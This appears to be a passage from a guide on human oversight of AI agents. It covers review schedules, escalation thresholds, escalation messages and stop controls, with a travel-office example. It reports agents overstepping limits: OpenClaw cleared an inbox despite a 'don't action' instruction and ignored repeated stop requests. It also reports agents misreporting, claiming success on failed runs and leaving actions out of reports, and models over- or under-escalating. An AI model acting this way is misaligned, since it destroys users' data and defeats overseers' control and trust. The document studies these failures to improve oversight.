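- *d*, to inspect one step during diagnosis
- *f*, to explain the correction
- *r*, for the agent to redo one step

All of these can differ from step to step, but the formula is easier to read if the costs are constant. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next review comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

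T(*i*, *j*) = *c* + P(no error) × V(*j*) + the sum, for each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *r* + V(*m* − 1)]

V(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end if the remaining reviews are in the best places. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If all the steps are correct, the task continues from *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects every step up to *m* and explains the correction, and the agent redoes everything from *m* to *j*. The task then continues from *m* − 1, the last correct step. The redone steps can fail again. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps because it takes the same time under every schedule.

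A program can find the best review schedule by working backwards from the last step, which is always followed by a review. Once the user has confirmed that step, the task is finished. If the user last confirmed the second-to-last step, the only option is to review at the end. One step earlier there are two options, so the program calculates how long the task would take with each and keeps the shorter one. Repeating this back to the start produces a table of the best next review for every step the user might have confirmed last. The same table applies if the user finds an error and the task falls back. If the agent changes its plan, the program recalculates the table for the remaining steps.

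### Two steps by hand

In an example task with two steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.7. Correction time can be left out because the user has to correct every error no matter when the reviews happen. The user keeps the same review schedule after a redo.

Start with the second step, after the user has confirmed the first. If V is the expected time from here, the user pays for one confirmation. With probability 0.3, the user also inspects the step, the agent redoes it, and they are back where they started:

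V = *c* + 0.3 × (*d* + *r* + V), so V = [*c* + 0.3 × (*d* + *r*)] / 0.7

If every operation takes 1 unit, V is 1.6 / 0.7, or about 2.29. With a review after each step, the user goes through this process twice, which takes 2V, or about 4.57 units.

With a single review at the end, there are three possible outcomes. Both steps are right with probability 0.49. The first step is wrong with probability 0.3, in which case the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole task is open again. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, only the second step is wrong. The user then inspects two steps and the agent redoes one, with the first step now confirmed. If E is the expected time:

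E = *c* + 0.3 × (*d* + 2*r* + E) + 0.21 × (2*d* + *r* + V)

0.7 × E = 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.21 × (3 + 2.29) = 3.01, so E = 4.30

The single review is slightly faster. Now suppose that redoing a step costs 5 and the other costs stay at 1. V rises to 2.8 / 0.7 = 4.00, so reviewing after each step takes 8.00 units. For the single review:

0.7 × E = 1 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.21 × (7 + 4) = 6.61, so E = 9.44

Separating the time for checking from the number of redone steps shows why the order reverses:

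| | One review at the end | A review after each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent confirming and diagnosing | 3.01 | 3.71 |
| Average number of steps redone | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Total if a redo costs 1 | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| Total if a redo costs 5 | 9.44 | 8.00 |

The first step fails 0.43 times on average before it succeeds (0.3 / 0.7). If the user reviews only at the end, each of those failures also wastes a run of the second step. The extra review prevents this waste but adds 0.70 units of checking. It saves time only if 0.43 × *r* is greater than 0.70, that is, if a redo takes more than about 1.63 units.

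The best number of reviews also depends heavily on the agent's reliability. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which a confirmation took 10 units of time, each inspection 3 and each redo 10. When the success probability per step was 0.70 or less, the best schedule had a review after nearly every step. Above 0.80, the number of reviews fell quickly, and at 0.99 only the final one remained. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the others, the best schedule placed reviews closer together there.

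### The test with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent with a fixed speed and planted errors. The agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played Overcooked in 16. Each person did every task twice with different content, once with the model's intermediate reviews and once with a single review at the end. They also did one trial without an error, so they wouldn't expect one every time.

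Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate reviews, 7 preferred the single review and 2 had no preference. Average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It fell by 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because users only had to consider the most recent steps.

Intermediate reviews saved more time when the error came earlier. They cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones.

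The average saving in ordinary use could well be smaller, because every pair of trials in the timing comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers used for their schedules, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and intermediate reviews would only add time to those runs. But a real run can also contain several errors, which would favour more reviews. The success rates came from trial runs with agents available at the time, so an office with a more reliable agent would need fewer reviews.

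The participants compared the schedule only with a single review at the end, so their preference doesn't show that the schedule beats a simple rule such as "check halfway". In the researchers' simulations, their schedule was slightly faster than the best of the schedules with reviews at random points. But the simulations used the model's own assumptions, so they can't show whether those assumptions hold for real work.

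In the model, a second of waiting for the agent also counts the same as a second of checking its work. Execution took up 78% of the participants' time, and most of the saving came from the agent having less to redo. That saving matters to someone who sits and waits, but 8 of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other things while the agent worked, and one found it hard to go back to a run after missing the right moment to check it. For such users, a redo takes less attention and every review takes more, which are both reasons for fewer reviews.

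### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong. In the eight-person study, however, participants had difficulty saying whether an agent had made an error when it chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections. The model also treats confirmed steps as permanently correct, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' idea of a correct result often shifted during a task, so users may no longer want work they have already confirmed.

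The model also assumes that an error spoils everything after it. This is often untrue in the travel office, since merging the Novaks doesn't affect the next family's booking. If Lena finds that merge at the end, the agent only has to redo the steps for the Novaks, so the model overestimates how much work must be redone when an error is found late. But if the agent merged them because it treats a shared phone number as proof of identity, it will probably make the same mistake on every tour. Reviewing the first few matches is therefore more useful than several later reviews.

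The least realistic assumption is that users notice every error at a review. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 regular users of agents to judge whether finished runs had succeeded. All the runs contained an error, either in the agent's work or in the instructions it received. Participants recognised the failure in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) with the usual chat display, and in 15 of 23 (65%) with a diagram of the steps and the data that passed between them. The study included no correct runs, so it can't show how often the diagram would cause false alarms.

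Participants who looked only at the output recognised the error in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the results, and assumed that the agent had assessed the candidates correctly. Participants who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, recognised the error in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so part of this difference may reflect who was more careful.

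Missed errors make the model's time estimates misleading. In the two-step example, 51% of first attempts contain an error. If the user notices only 30% of those, about 36% of all runs end with the user accepting a wrong result. These runs look efficient because nobody spends time diagnosing errors or redoing work. More reviews might not help much, since people can catch a smaller share of errors as requests accumulate.

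*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether an imperfect check is worth its cost. A check before a step can only catch errors that the step would inherit, so it pays for itself if:

cost of the check ≤ loss from a wrong result × chance that the step itself works × chance that its input is wrong × share of wrong inputs the check catches

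Suppose a wrong refund costs the office €480, the refund step works 95% of the time, and one refund in ten rests on a wrong match. If Lena catches 30% of the wrong matches, each check is worth up to 480 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about €13.70. If a better display helps her catch 65%, each check is worth up to about €29.60. The rates come from other people doing other tasks, but the example shows that improving what a review displays can be more useful than adding another review.

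### Steps that nobody can redo

Finally, the model assumes that the agent can redo any step. An email to Anna Novak breaks this assumption, because a review after it is sent can't prevent her from reading it. Setting a very high redo cost doesn't solve the problem. In the two-step example, it gives both schedules extremely high totals, because in both the user checks a step only after the agent has carried it out.

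An irreversible step therefore needs a review before it, even if none is scheduled. The only exception is a step that a standing rule has already settled, such as sending the office's standard email. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory reviews for high-stakes actions as future work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation whenever the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

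This review has to cover both the action and the steps that led to it. Once Lena has confirmed all the earlier work, the task effectively splits in two, and the model can schedule the reviews in each part separately.

The agent needs fewer reviews if it does the reversible work first and holds back the rest. Lena can then check many related decisions at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that improves advertising models. The agent works independently within each of five stages, and at the end of each stage an engineer can let it continue, ask for changes or stop it.

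For the forty tours, suppose the customer records came from an old system without dates of birth, so the office's rules can't settle any of the matches. Asking about every pair separately could mean dozens of requests. Three review points would cover the same work:

| Review point | What Lena checks | Why there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first five matches | Whether the agent's way of recognising the same person works | A bad method would repeat its errors on every tour |
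| Before the first cancellation | Each pair the agent has merged, with both full names and the bookings | The office may be unable to reverse the cancellations, refunds and emails that follow |
| After the last email | Refunds and bookings against the list she approved | A payment may have failed, or the agent may have departed from the list |

If the middle list has hundreds of pairs, Lena will probably start to skim. The office should then split the list into smaller batches or find another fact, such as a home address, that lets a rule settle the easy cases.

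### Estimating success rates and redo times

An office can estimate its agent's success rates from its own logs. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a rate from a published test and updating it as results come in. They use the Beta–Bernoulli model, a standard statistical method in which the published rate counts as a small number of earlier cases. Suppose an agent matched customers correctly 70% of the time in a published test, and the office counts this as ten cases, 7 right and 3 wrong. If the agent then gets 45 of 50 real matches right, the new estimate is (7 + 45) / (10 + 50), or 87%.

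The office should keep a separate count for each kind of step, since searching a mailbox is easier than deciding whether two people are the same. It should also stop counting a run at its first error. The model's success rates apply only to steps that start from a correct state, so what happens after an error is little help in estimating them.

Someone also has to judge which steps succeeded, and they can't rely on the agent's own reports. In tests reported in *CURA* (2026), agents that operate a computer claimed success in 90% of their failed runs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that coding agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

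A user's acceptance doesn't prove that a step was correct either. If 20 of 100 matches are wrong and users notice only 6, the logged success rate will be 94% instead of 80%, and the model will schedule too few reviews. A better method is to have somebody compare a random sample of finished steps with the original records. This takes time, but the office can keep the sample small and repeat the check when the agent or the booking system changes.

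Redo times also need measuring. In a pilot with 12 coding tasks, *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) compared how long an agent took to recover from a failure with and without a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state. The first snapshot protected work that first took 156.5 seconds, but it saved only 100.0 seconds. A second snapshot, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved no measurable time. An agent works out its earlier steps again instead of replaying them, which can take more or less time than before. The tasks had only three or four steps, with most of the work in the first, so the exact figures won't carry over to other jobs. An office can time a few real redos instead, and time them again if it introduces snapshots that make redoing work faster.

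A review schedule can also change during a run. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an automated reviewer can let an agent continue but bring the next review forward if the run looks doubtful, and the agent can ask for a review. Reviews can also become less frequent as the agent succeeds. One of the 48 participants compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would check until the employee had done the task correctly several times. Updating the success rates has the same effect, because each confirmed success raises the estimate and moves later reviews further apart. Reviews before irreversible steps should stay where they are.

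## When the agent should hand a decision to a person

Scheduled reviews and approval requests happen at points chosen in advance. Between those points, an agent can face a decision it shouldn't make alone. Escalation means handing that decision to a person.

Agents contact people for several reasons, and each calls for a different kind of answer:

| Message | What the agent lacks | Example | Who can answer |
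| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying question | The user's meaning | Does "duplicates" include people who booked two different tours? | Lena, who wrote the instruction |
| Request for authority | Permission | A customer wants his refund paid to an account the office has never used | The office manager |
| Report of being stuck | A method that works | The payment server has rejected the same refund three times | Whoever looks after the payment system |
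| Full handover | Any useful way to continue | An angry customer wants to talk to a person | A colleague who takes over the case |

After a full handover the agent stops working on the case, so the colleague needs the case's whole history. After sending one of the other messages, the agent needs only an answer to carry on. The distinction also affects escalation rates. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a customer-service reply as an escalation only if it connects the customer with a human agent, so a clarifying question doesn't count. An office that counted both would report a higher rate for the same conversations.

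### What should trigger an escalation

The harness can detect some triggers without relying on the model's judgement. It can compare a refund with the agent's spending limit, look up whether the next step is irreversible, and count failed attempts, as Claude Code does when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

Conflicting instructions and low confidence are harder because the model has to notice them. Lena might ask for a refund that the office's terms rule out, and the agent might follow whichever text it read last. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this ability by withholding information that an agent needs. Models that completed 75–89% of the tasks with full information completed only 4–24% when they could ask for the missing information but had to decide whether to do so.

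Counting failures is more dependable, but it also produces unnecessary escalations. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026) examined 224 escalated queries in a university support system. The system escalated 46 of them because of repeated ambiguity, but 25 of those were stray control codes that no person could have answered. It escalated the other 178 after repeated skips, and students resolved about 30% of these themselves.

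A trigger can also fire too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compared chats that staff took over from an agent with similar chats that staff had handled from the start. When staff took over because of the agent's technical limits, chats lasted 19.1% longer, with no detectable loss of quality. When they took over after the customer's mood had worsened, chats lasted 40.8% longer and staff were much less able to restore the quality of service. An AI travel agent should therefore hand over a complaint at the first sign of anger.

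### Deriving a threshold for confidence

How confident should the agent be before it acts alone? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the answer from two costs. Asking costs *a*, which is mainly the person's time. A wrong action costs *e*, and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average. It should therefore ask when

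*a* < (1 − *p*) × *e*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *a*/*e*

If an error is four times as bad as having to ask, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% confident (1 − 1/4) that it is right, and otherwise ask.

Suppose each question costs the travel office €4 of Lena's time. A wrong merge that staff notice and reverse might cost €16, which gives the 75% threshold. If the merge leads straight to a cancelled seat and a wrong refund of €480, the threshold rises to about 99%. An irreversible next step is a good trigger because errors then cost so much that almost no level of confidence is enough. The office should still keep a fixed rule for such steps, because both the cost and the agent's confidence are estimates.

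The same formula can be used to calculate the loss from overconfidence. Suppose asking a person counts as a loss of 1 unit and an error as a loss of 4. An agent that is right 70% of the time should ask, for a loss of 1. If it believes it is right 85% of the time, it acts instead, and because it is still wrong 30% of the time, it loses an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units. Its overconfidence adds 0.2 units of loss per decision, or 20 units over a hundred such decisions, which equals the loss from asking twenty questions.

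An underconfident agent can waste the same amount. If it is right 80% of the time but estimates 70%, it asks a question that costs 1 unit when acting would have cost 0.8 on average. But a needless question never wastes more than the cost of asking, while the waste from overconfidence grows with the cost of an error. An error on the €480 refund costs 120 times as much as asking, so an agent that is right 90% of the time but estimates 100% acts without asking and wastes an average of 11 units per decision.

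### When the person can also be wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the person always answers correctly. Dropping this assumption takes one more step, which isn't in their paper. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability *h*, asking costs *a* + *h* × *e*, because some errors happen anyway. The agent should then ask when

*a* + *h* × *e* < (1 − *p*) × *e*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *h* − *a*/*e*

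The threshold falls by *h*. If an error is four times as bad as a question and Lena is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. The agent that is right 70% of the time should now act, because its expected loss is 1.2 units if it acts and 1.4 if it asks.

If the person only guesses, *h* is 50% and the threshold falls to 25%. I would take this to mean that the agent is asking the wrong person, although the formula, taken literally, implies that the agent should act on a weak hunch. The formula also leaves out the option of doing nothing for now. Leaving two bookings in place until somebody has phoned the customer may do little harm beyond delaying a refund.

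An office should estimate *h* from the questions the agent actually asks, because these are the difficult cases, which people will get wrong more often than usual. It should repeat the estimate if the number of requests or the content of the messages changes.

### The thresholds models already have

An agent has a threshold for escalating decisions even if nobody has set one. To measure it, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used four sets of real data and asked eight models to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each scenario included a hint and how often it was right. For example, one hint was that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got a loan. After predicting, the model chose whether to implement its answer or escalate.

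The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it would usually act on a hint only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was over 100%, which means they would usually escalate even if the hint were always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a higher threshold of 91%, but in the Qwen3.5 family the larger model had the higher threshold, 81% compared with 56%.

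To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and compared the new escalation rate with the earlier results. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was. This measure is indirect, since removing the hint might also change the escalation rate for other reasons. Still, some of the errors were large. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on comments. This is another reason to keep separate counts for each kind of decision.

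DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both:

| Share of choices that matched the 75% rule | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

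Stating the cost had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B until the model could also reason about that cost. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the figures are rough.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which means they trained it further, on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. The model then made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases, even on the film data, which the training had left out. But when the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error was weighted four times as heavily as asking. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up.

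The experiment doesn't settle how a working agent would behave, because nobody tells such an agent that its next merge has a 91% chance of being right. The agent has to estimate this itself, and to recognise that it is making a decision at all. It usually has more than two options, and an early error can affect later steps. The eight models tested are also older than those behind today's leading agents, so their thresholds may not carry over.

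An office can partly replace the missing hint with success rates from its own checked samples. If 24 of 40 matches with the same phone number but different first names were right, the harness can estimate a 60% chance that the next such match is right. Comparing that estimate with a threshold is simple arithmetic, so ordinary code should do it, and the model's caution then no longer matters for that kind of case.

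### Asking a stronger model first

A cheap model can also pass a difficult step to a more capable one. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes each action, and the harness measures the small model's uncertainty from the probabilities that model assigned to the words of the action. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a large model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs so that the large model would be called about five times per run.

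In a text game about household chores, a small model succeeded in 68.3% of runs and a large one in 79.3%. When the large model took over about 15% of the steps, the pair succeeded in 79.0%, at a cost of $15.39 instead of $52.44. Choosing those steps at random gave 76.0%, so most of the gain came from the large model's help, regardless of which steps it took. The handoffs also tended to come late in the run, after the small model had already run into trouble. In the travel office, the agent could already have sent the email to Anna Novak by then.

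In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) lets the small model stop partway through an answer. The system updates an estimate of the small model's chance of success with every word and hands over to the stronger model when the estimate falls too low. At the end of the answer, the threshold is the stronger model's success rate minus the ratio of the handover cost to the error cost. This is the same formula as for a fallible person, with the success rate in place of 1 − *h*. Shaikh also proves that, at the right threshold, the average loss is at most the error cost times the average gap between estimated and true chances. In the earlier example, that limit is 4 × 0.15, or 0.6 units, and the actual loss was 0.2.

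In one run with one pair of small models, the weaker model handed 37% of 257 programming tasks to the stronger one, which raised the share solved from 62.3% to 74.7%. The stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the weaker one failed, so a better model won't necessarily correct a weaker one's mistakes. The weaker model may also be confident in a wrong answer and never hand the task over. When Shaikh added more confidently wrong answers to a simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases the system escalated fell from 47% to 37%.

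An agent stuck on a technical problem can reasonably consult a stronger model first, because the model answers within seconds and doesn't get tired. But the model can't determine what Lena meant by "duplicates" or give the agent permission to pay a new account, so the agent should take those questions straight to a person. Both methods also need access to word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

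Handing over to a person also differs from handing over to another model. Shaikh passes on the partial reasoning, the tool calls and their results as text. Another model can read all of that at once, but a person checking the message between phone calls can't.

### Writing the message

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, includes a format for short questions in the middle of a task. Each question has a limited set of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody responds. In one example, an agent asks which of two orders to cancel. The draft reports no tests with users, but the format addresses two practical problems with open questions such as "How should I proceed?", which make the reader work out the options and give the agent nothing to do if no answer comes.

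A person who hasn't followed the run also needs to know what the agent has already changed. Suppose Peter Brandt really was booked twice on the Lisbon tour. The agent has cancelled one seat, but his card has expired, and he has asked for the money in a bank account. Only Marta, the office manager, may approve payments to new accounts. The agent could send her this:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Decision needed | May we refund €480 to a bank account that Peter Brandt sent us by email? |
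| Why you | You approve payments to new accounts. |
| Done so far | The agent cancelled his duplicate seat today at 10:12. His other seat is unaffected. The refund to his card failed, and no money has left the office. |
| Evidence | His email of 5 October gives the account number and came from the address in his booking. Nobody has confirmed the number by phone. [Read the email] |
| Options | I've confirmed the account by phone, pay it / Ask him for another card / I'll handle this refund myself |
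| Without an answer | The agent pays nothing. It asks your deputy, Tomas, on Thursday at 12:00. If he doesn't answer either, the refund goes on Lena's list of unpaid refunds. |
| Deadline | Friday 9 October, 12:00, when the 14 days we promise for refunds run out |

The option that releases the money includes the phone call because someone who had broken into Peter's mailbox could have sent the same email. The third option hands the whole request to a person, and the agent must then take no further action on the refund.

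### Unanswered questions and the person who gets them all

An unanswered request must not count as permission. Someone with the necessary authority should decide beforehand what the agent does if nobody answers, and it should be the option easiest to reverse. For Peter's refund, that means paying nothing. Waiting isn't always harmless. If a hotel will release a reserved room at 18:00, the office could authorise the agent in advance to spend up to €20 extending the reservation.

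The system should also record why there was no decision. Marta may have refused, declined to decide, or never received the message. Shahid and colleagues require systems to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout or a failure. If Marta declines to decide, the agent needs to ask another person at once. If she never received the message, the agent should send it again.

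The agent needs a deputy to turn to for every kind of decision, because questions tend to go to one person. *What Students Actually Ask* could identify who was responsible for 1,408 resolutions in the university system. One administrator handled 72.7% of them, and nobody else handled more than 4.5%. If that administrator is ill, most questions wait. The agent should also consider who is likely to know the answer, as well as who has the authority to decide. Marta may approve any refund, but Lena is more likely to know whether two customers are related.

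*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that may need the same person at once. Each agent can look for a missing fact in old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one example, a single unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, and this is still the best policy in the model. A low number of questions therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is good.

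A fixed priority score can't give the best order for answering, because the order of two tasks can depend on what else is waiting. In another example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for the third task. A simple interface can apply part of this idea by showing which agents are still searching and which are completely blocked. The model treats all answers as correct, so it doesn't count the errors a tired person would make.

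Batching questions lowers the cost of each one. Suppose an interruption costs Lena €3 and each answer €1. A single question then costs €4, while ten together cost €13, or €1.30 each. If an error costs €16, the confidence the agent needs to act without asking rises from 75% to about 92%, so it becomes worth asking about more cases. Only questions that can wait belong in a batch. If ten of them concern the same doubt, such as a shared phone number, the agent should ask for a rule instead.

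### Measuring missed and needless escalations

An escalation is needless if the agent would have done the right thing anyway. The office can count how often the person's answer matches the agent's proposal, but many matches are normal. If an agent correctly asks whenever it has a 70% chance of being right, about seven in ten answers will match its proposals. The office can compare the match rate with the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask. If the threshold for merges is 75% and Lena agrees with 95% of the proposals, the agent is asking too often, unless she is approving them without reading them.

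Missed escalations don't appear in the log, because the agent never asked for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the missed share as the proportion of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone. The paper's method estimates this share by asking for help in a small random sample of the cases the agent would have handled by itself.

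Suppose the agent is confident about 1,000 matches. The office sends a random 50 of them to Lena before the agent acts, and she corrects 2. This suggests about 40 errors in the 1,000. If she also corrected 60 of the matches the agent did ask about, the agent failed to ask in roughly 40 of the 100 cases where asking would have helped. Because the estimate is based on only two corrections, the true number of errors in the 1,000 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to about 140. The office should collect several months of samples before it changes a threshold.

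Kiyani and colleagues used such feedback to train a separate program that decides when to ask. They compared it with agents that decided for themselves, on four kinds of task with three models. At the same missed share, one version of the program asked less often than the agents in all 12 combinations of task and model. The help came from datasets, database queries and a stronger model, so the tests don't show how the method works with a person who gets tired or makes mistakes.

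*HiL-Bench* uses a single score, Ask-F1, that rewards an agent for asking necessary questions and penalises it for asking unnecessary ones, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An office evaluating its own agent should count missed and unnecessary questions separately and multiply each count by the cost of that error, because one missed question about a €480 refund can cost as much as 120 unnecessary ones.

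## Stopping the agent and restoring what it changed

Limits, approval requests and questions to staff will all let some errors through. Once an error has happened, recovery takes seven steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Stop the agent and everything it has started.
3. List what it changed, including changes nobody has complained about.
4. Choose a restore point, which is an earlier state to go back to.
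5. Restore that state.
6. Verify that the error is gone and that other people's work is still there.
7. Let the agent resume, or finish the job by hand.

The order matters because a list of the agent's changes goes out of date immediately if the agent is still running. Starting to restore before the list is complete may also overwrite the only evidence of what else went wrong.

### An agent that kept going

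In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her personal email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent began clearing the inbox anyway, and carried on after she told it to stop at least twice, in different words. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and end its processes.

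The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. The executive's real inbox was much larger, so the harness condensed the session and lost the instruction to wait, as had happened in some of the file reports.

Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's entry *Summer Yue* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. The Daily Star reports that the agent moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. If the Daily Star is right, Yue could have recovered most of them.

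The lost instruction explains why the agent started but not why it kept going after she told it to stop. A "stop" typed into a chat is a message for the model to read. The harness may not deliver it until the current command has finished, and the model may then disregard it. Either could have happened here. A stop control therefore has to act on the harness, the operating system or the outside service. It also has to work from wherever the user is, because an agent that deletes five messages a second will delete another 300 in the minute it takes someone to reach the computer.

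### How often people interrupt

Users interrupt agents regularly, not only in emergencies. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is the agent's work after one message from the user.) The share of sessions in which users let everything run without approval also rose, from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with roughly 750 sessions.

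Experienced users may be replacing approvals with supervision during the run. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code at the time asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting their settings. The figures also don't show how many interruptions caught a mistake, since a user may interrupt to add a detail or because the agent is slow.

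If people interrupt one turn in eleven, most interruptions should take little effort and be easy to continue from. An interface can offer a pause, which holds the next tool call while the user types a correction, and a separate stop, which also cuts off the agent's access. If every interruption erased the session, people would hesitate to interrupt.

### What a stop control has to stop

When Lena presses stop, the agent may already have sent requests or started programs that continue after it stops.

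| What may still happen | What the stop control does | Example in the travel office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model proposes another tool call | The harness refuses all new calls | The agent can't merge another pair of customers |
| Calls are waiting in a queue | The harness removes them and shows them to the user | Five cancellations never reach the database |
| A call is in progress | The harness cancels it if the other system allows that, and otherwise finds out how it ended | The payment company confirms whether it paid the refund |
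| Programs or other agents continue the work | The operating system ends everything the agent started | A script stops renaming customer files |
| A program on another server still has a password or token | The outside service suspends that credential | The script can no longer write to the database |
| A job is due to run later | The scheduler cancels it | Tonight's batch of emails doesn't go out |

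Calls still in progress when the agent is stopped need the most care. Closing the connection to the payment company doesn't cancel a refund the company has already accepted, so the interface should show each of these calls as completed, cancelled or unknown. It should never show "stopped" for a call whose result nobody has checked.

Someone can also stop the agent between two steps that belong together, such as cancelling a seat and refunding it. If both steps change one database, the designer can put them in a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. A refund goes through another company, so a transaction can't cover it. The interface has to show Lena which step is unfinished and let her decide what to do.

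Suspending the agent's credentials also prevents it from undoing anything, so restoration should run under a separate account that the agent can't use. The office can test the whole control by starting a long script in the test environment, pressing stop on a phone and measuring how long changes keep reaching the database.

### Five ways to keep the earlier state

Restoration depends on what somebody arranged before the run. The usual mechanisms protect different things:

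| Mechanism | How it preserves the earlier state | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version history | The program keeps the old value each time a record or file changes | It covers only what that program tracks |
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy of a whole state at one moment | Putting the whole copy back erases everyone's later work |
| Separate copy | The agent works on a copy until a person accepts the result | The live data may change in the meantime |
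| Delayed sending | The server holds a message for a set time | Nobody can recall the message after that |
| Soft deletion | The system hides an item and removes it permanently only after a waiting period | The agent may be able to empty the trash |

The waiting period for a message or deletion has to be long enough for someone to notice the agent's error. Emails could wait until Lena has reviewed the run, if the customers don't need them sooner. Copies and hidden items also have to be out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS's backups were not.

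The same undo can work in one program and fail in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text fields, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in an editor that allows formatting. The browser versions and test methods differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of browsers, but it is another reason to test a restoration before relying on it.

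### A filesystem that holds changes back

After studying the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that combines a separate copy with snapshots. They call it agent-native because it shows the effects of an agent's commands, lets people and agents undo them, and controls which files the agent can access.

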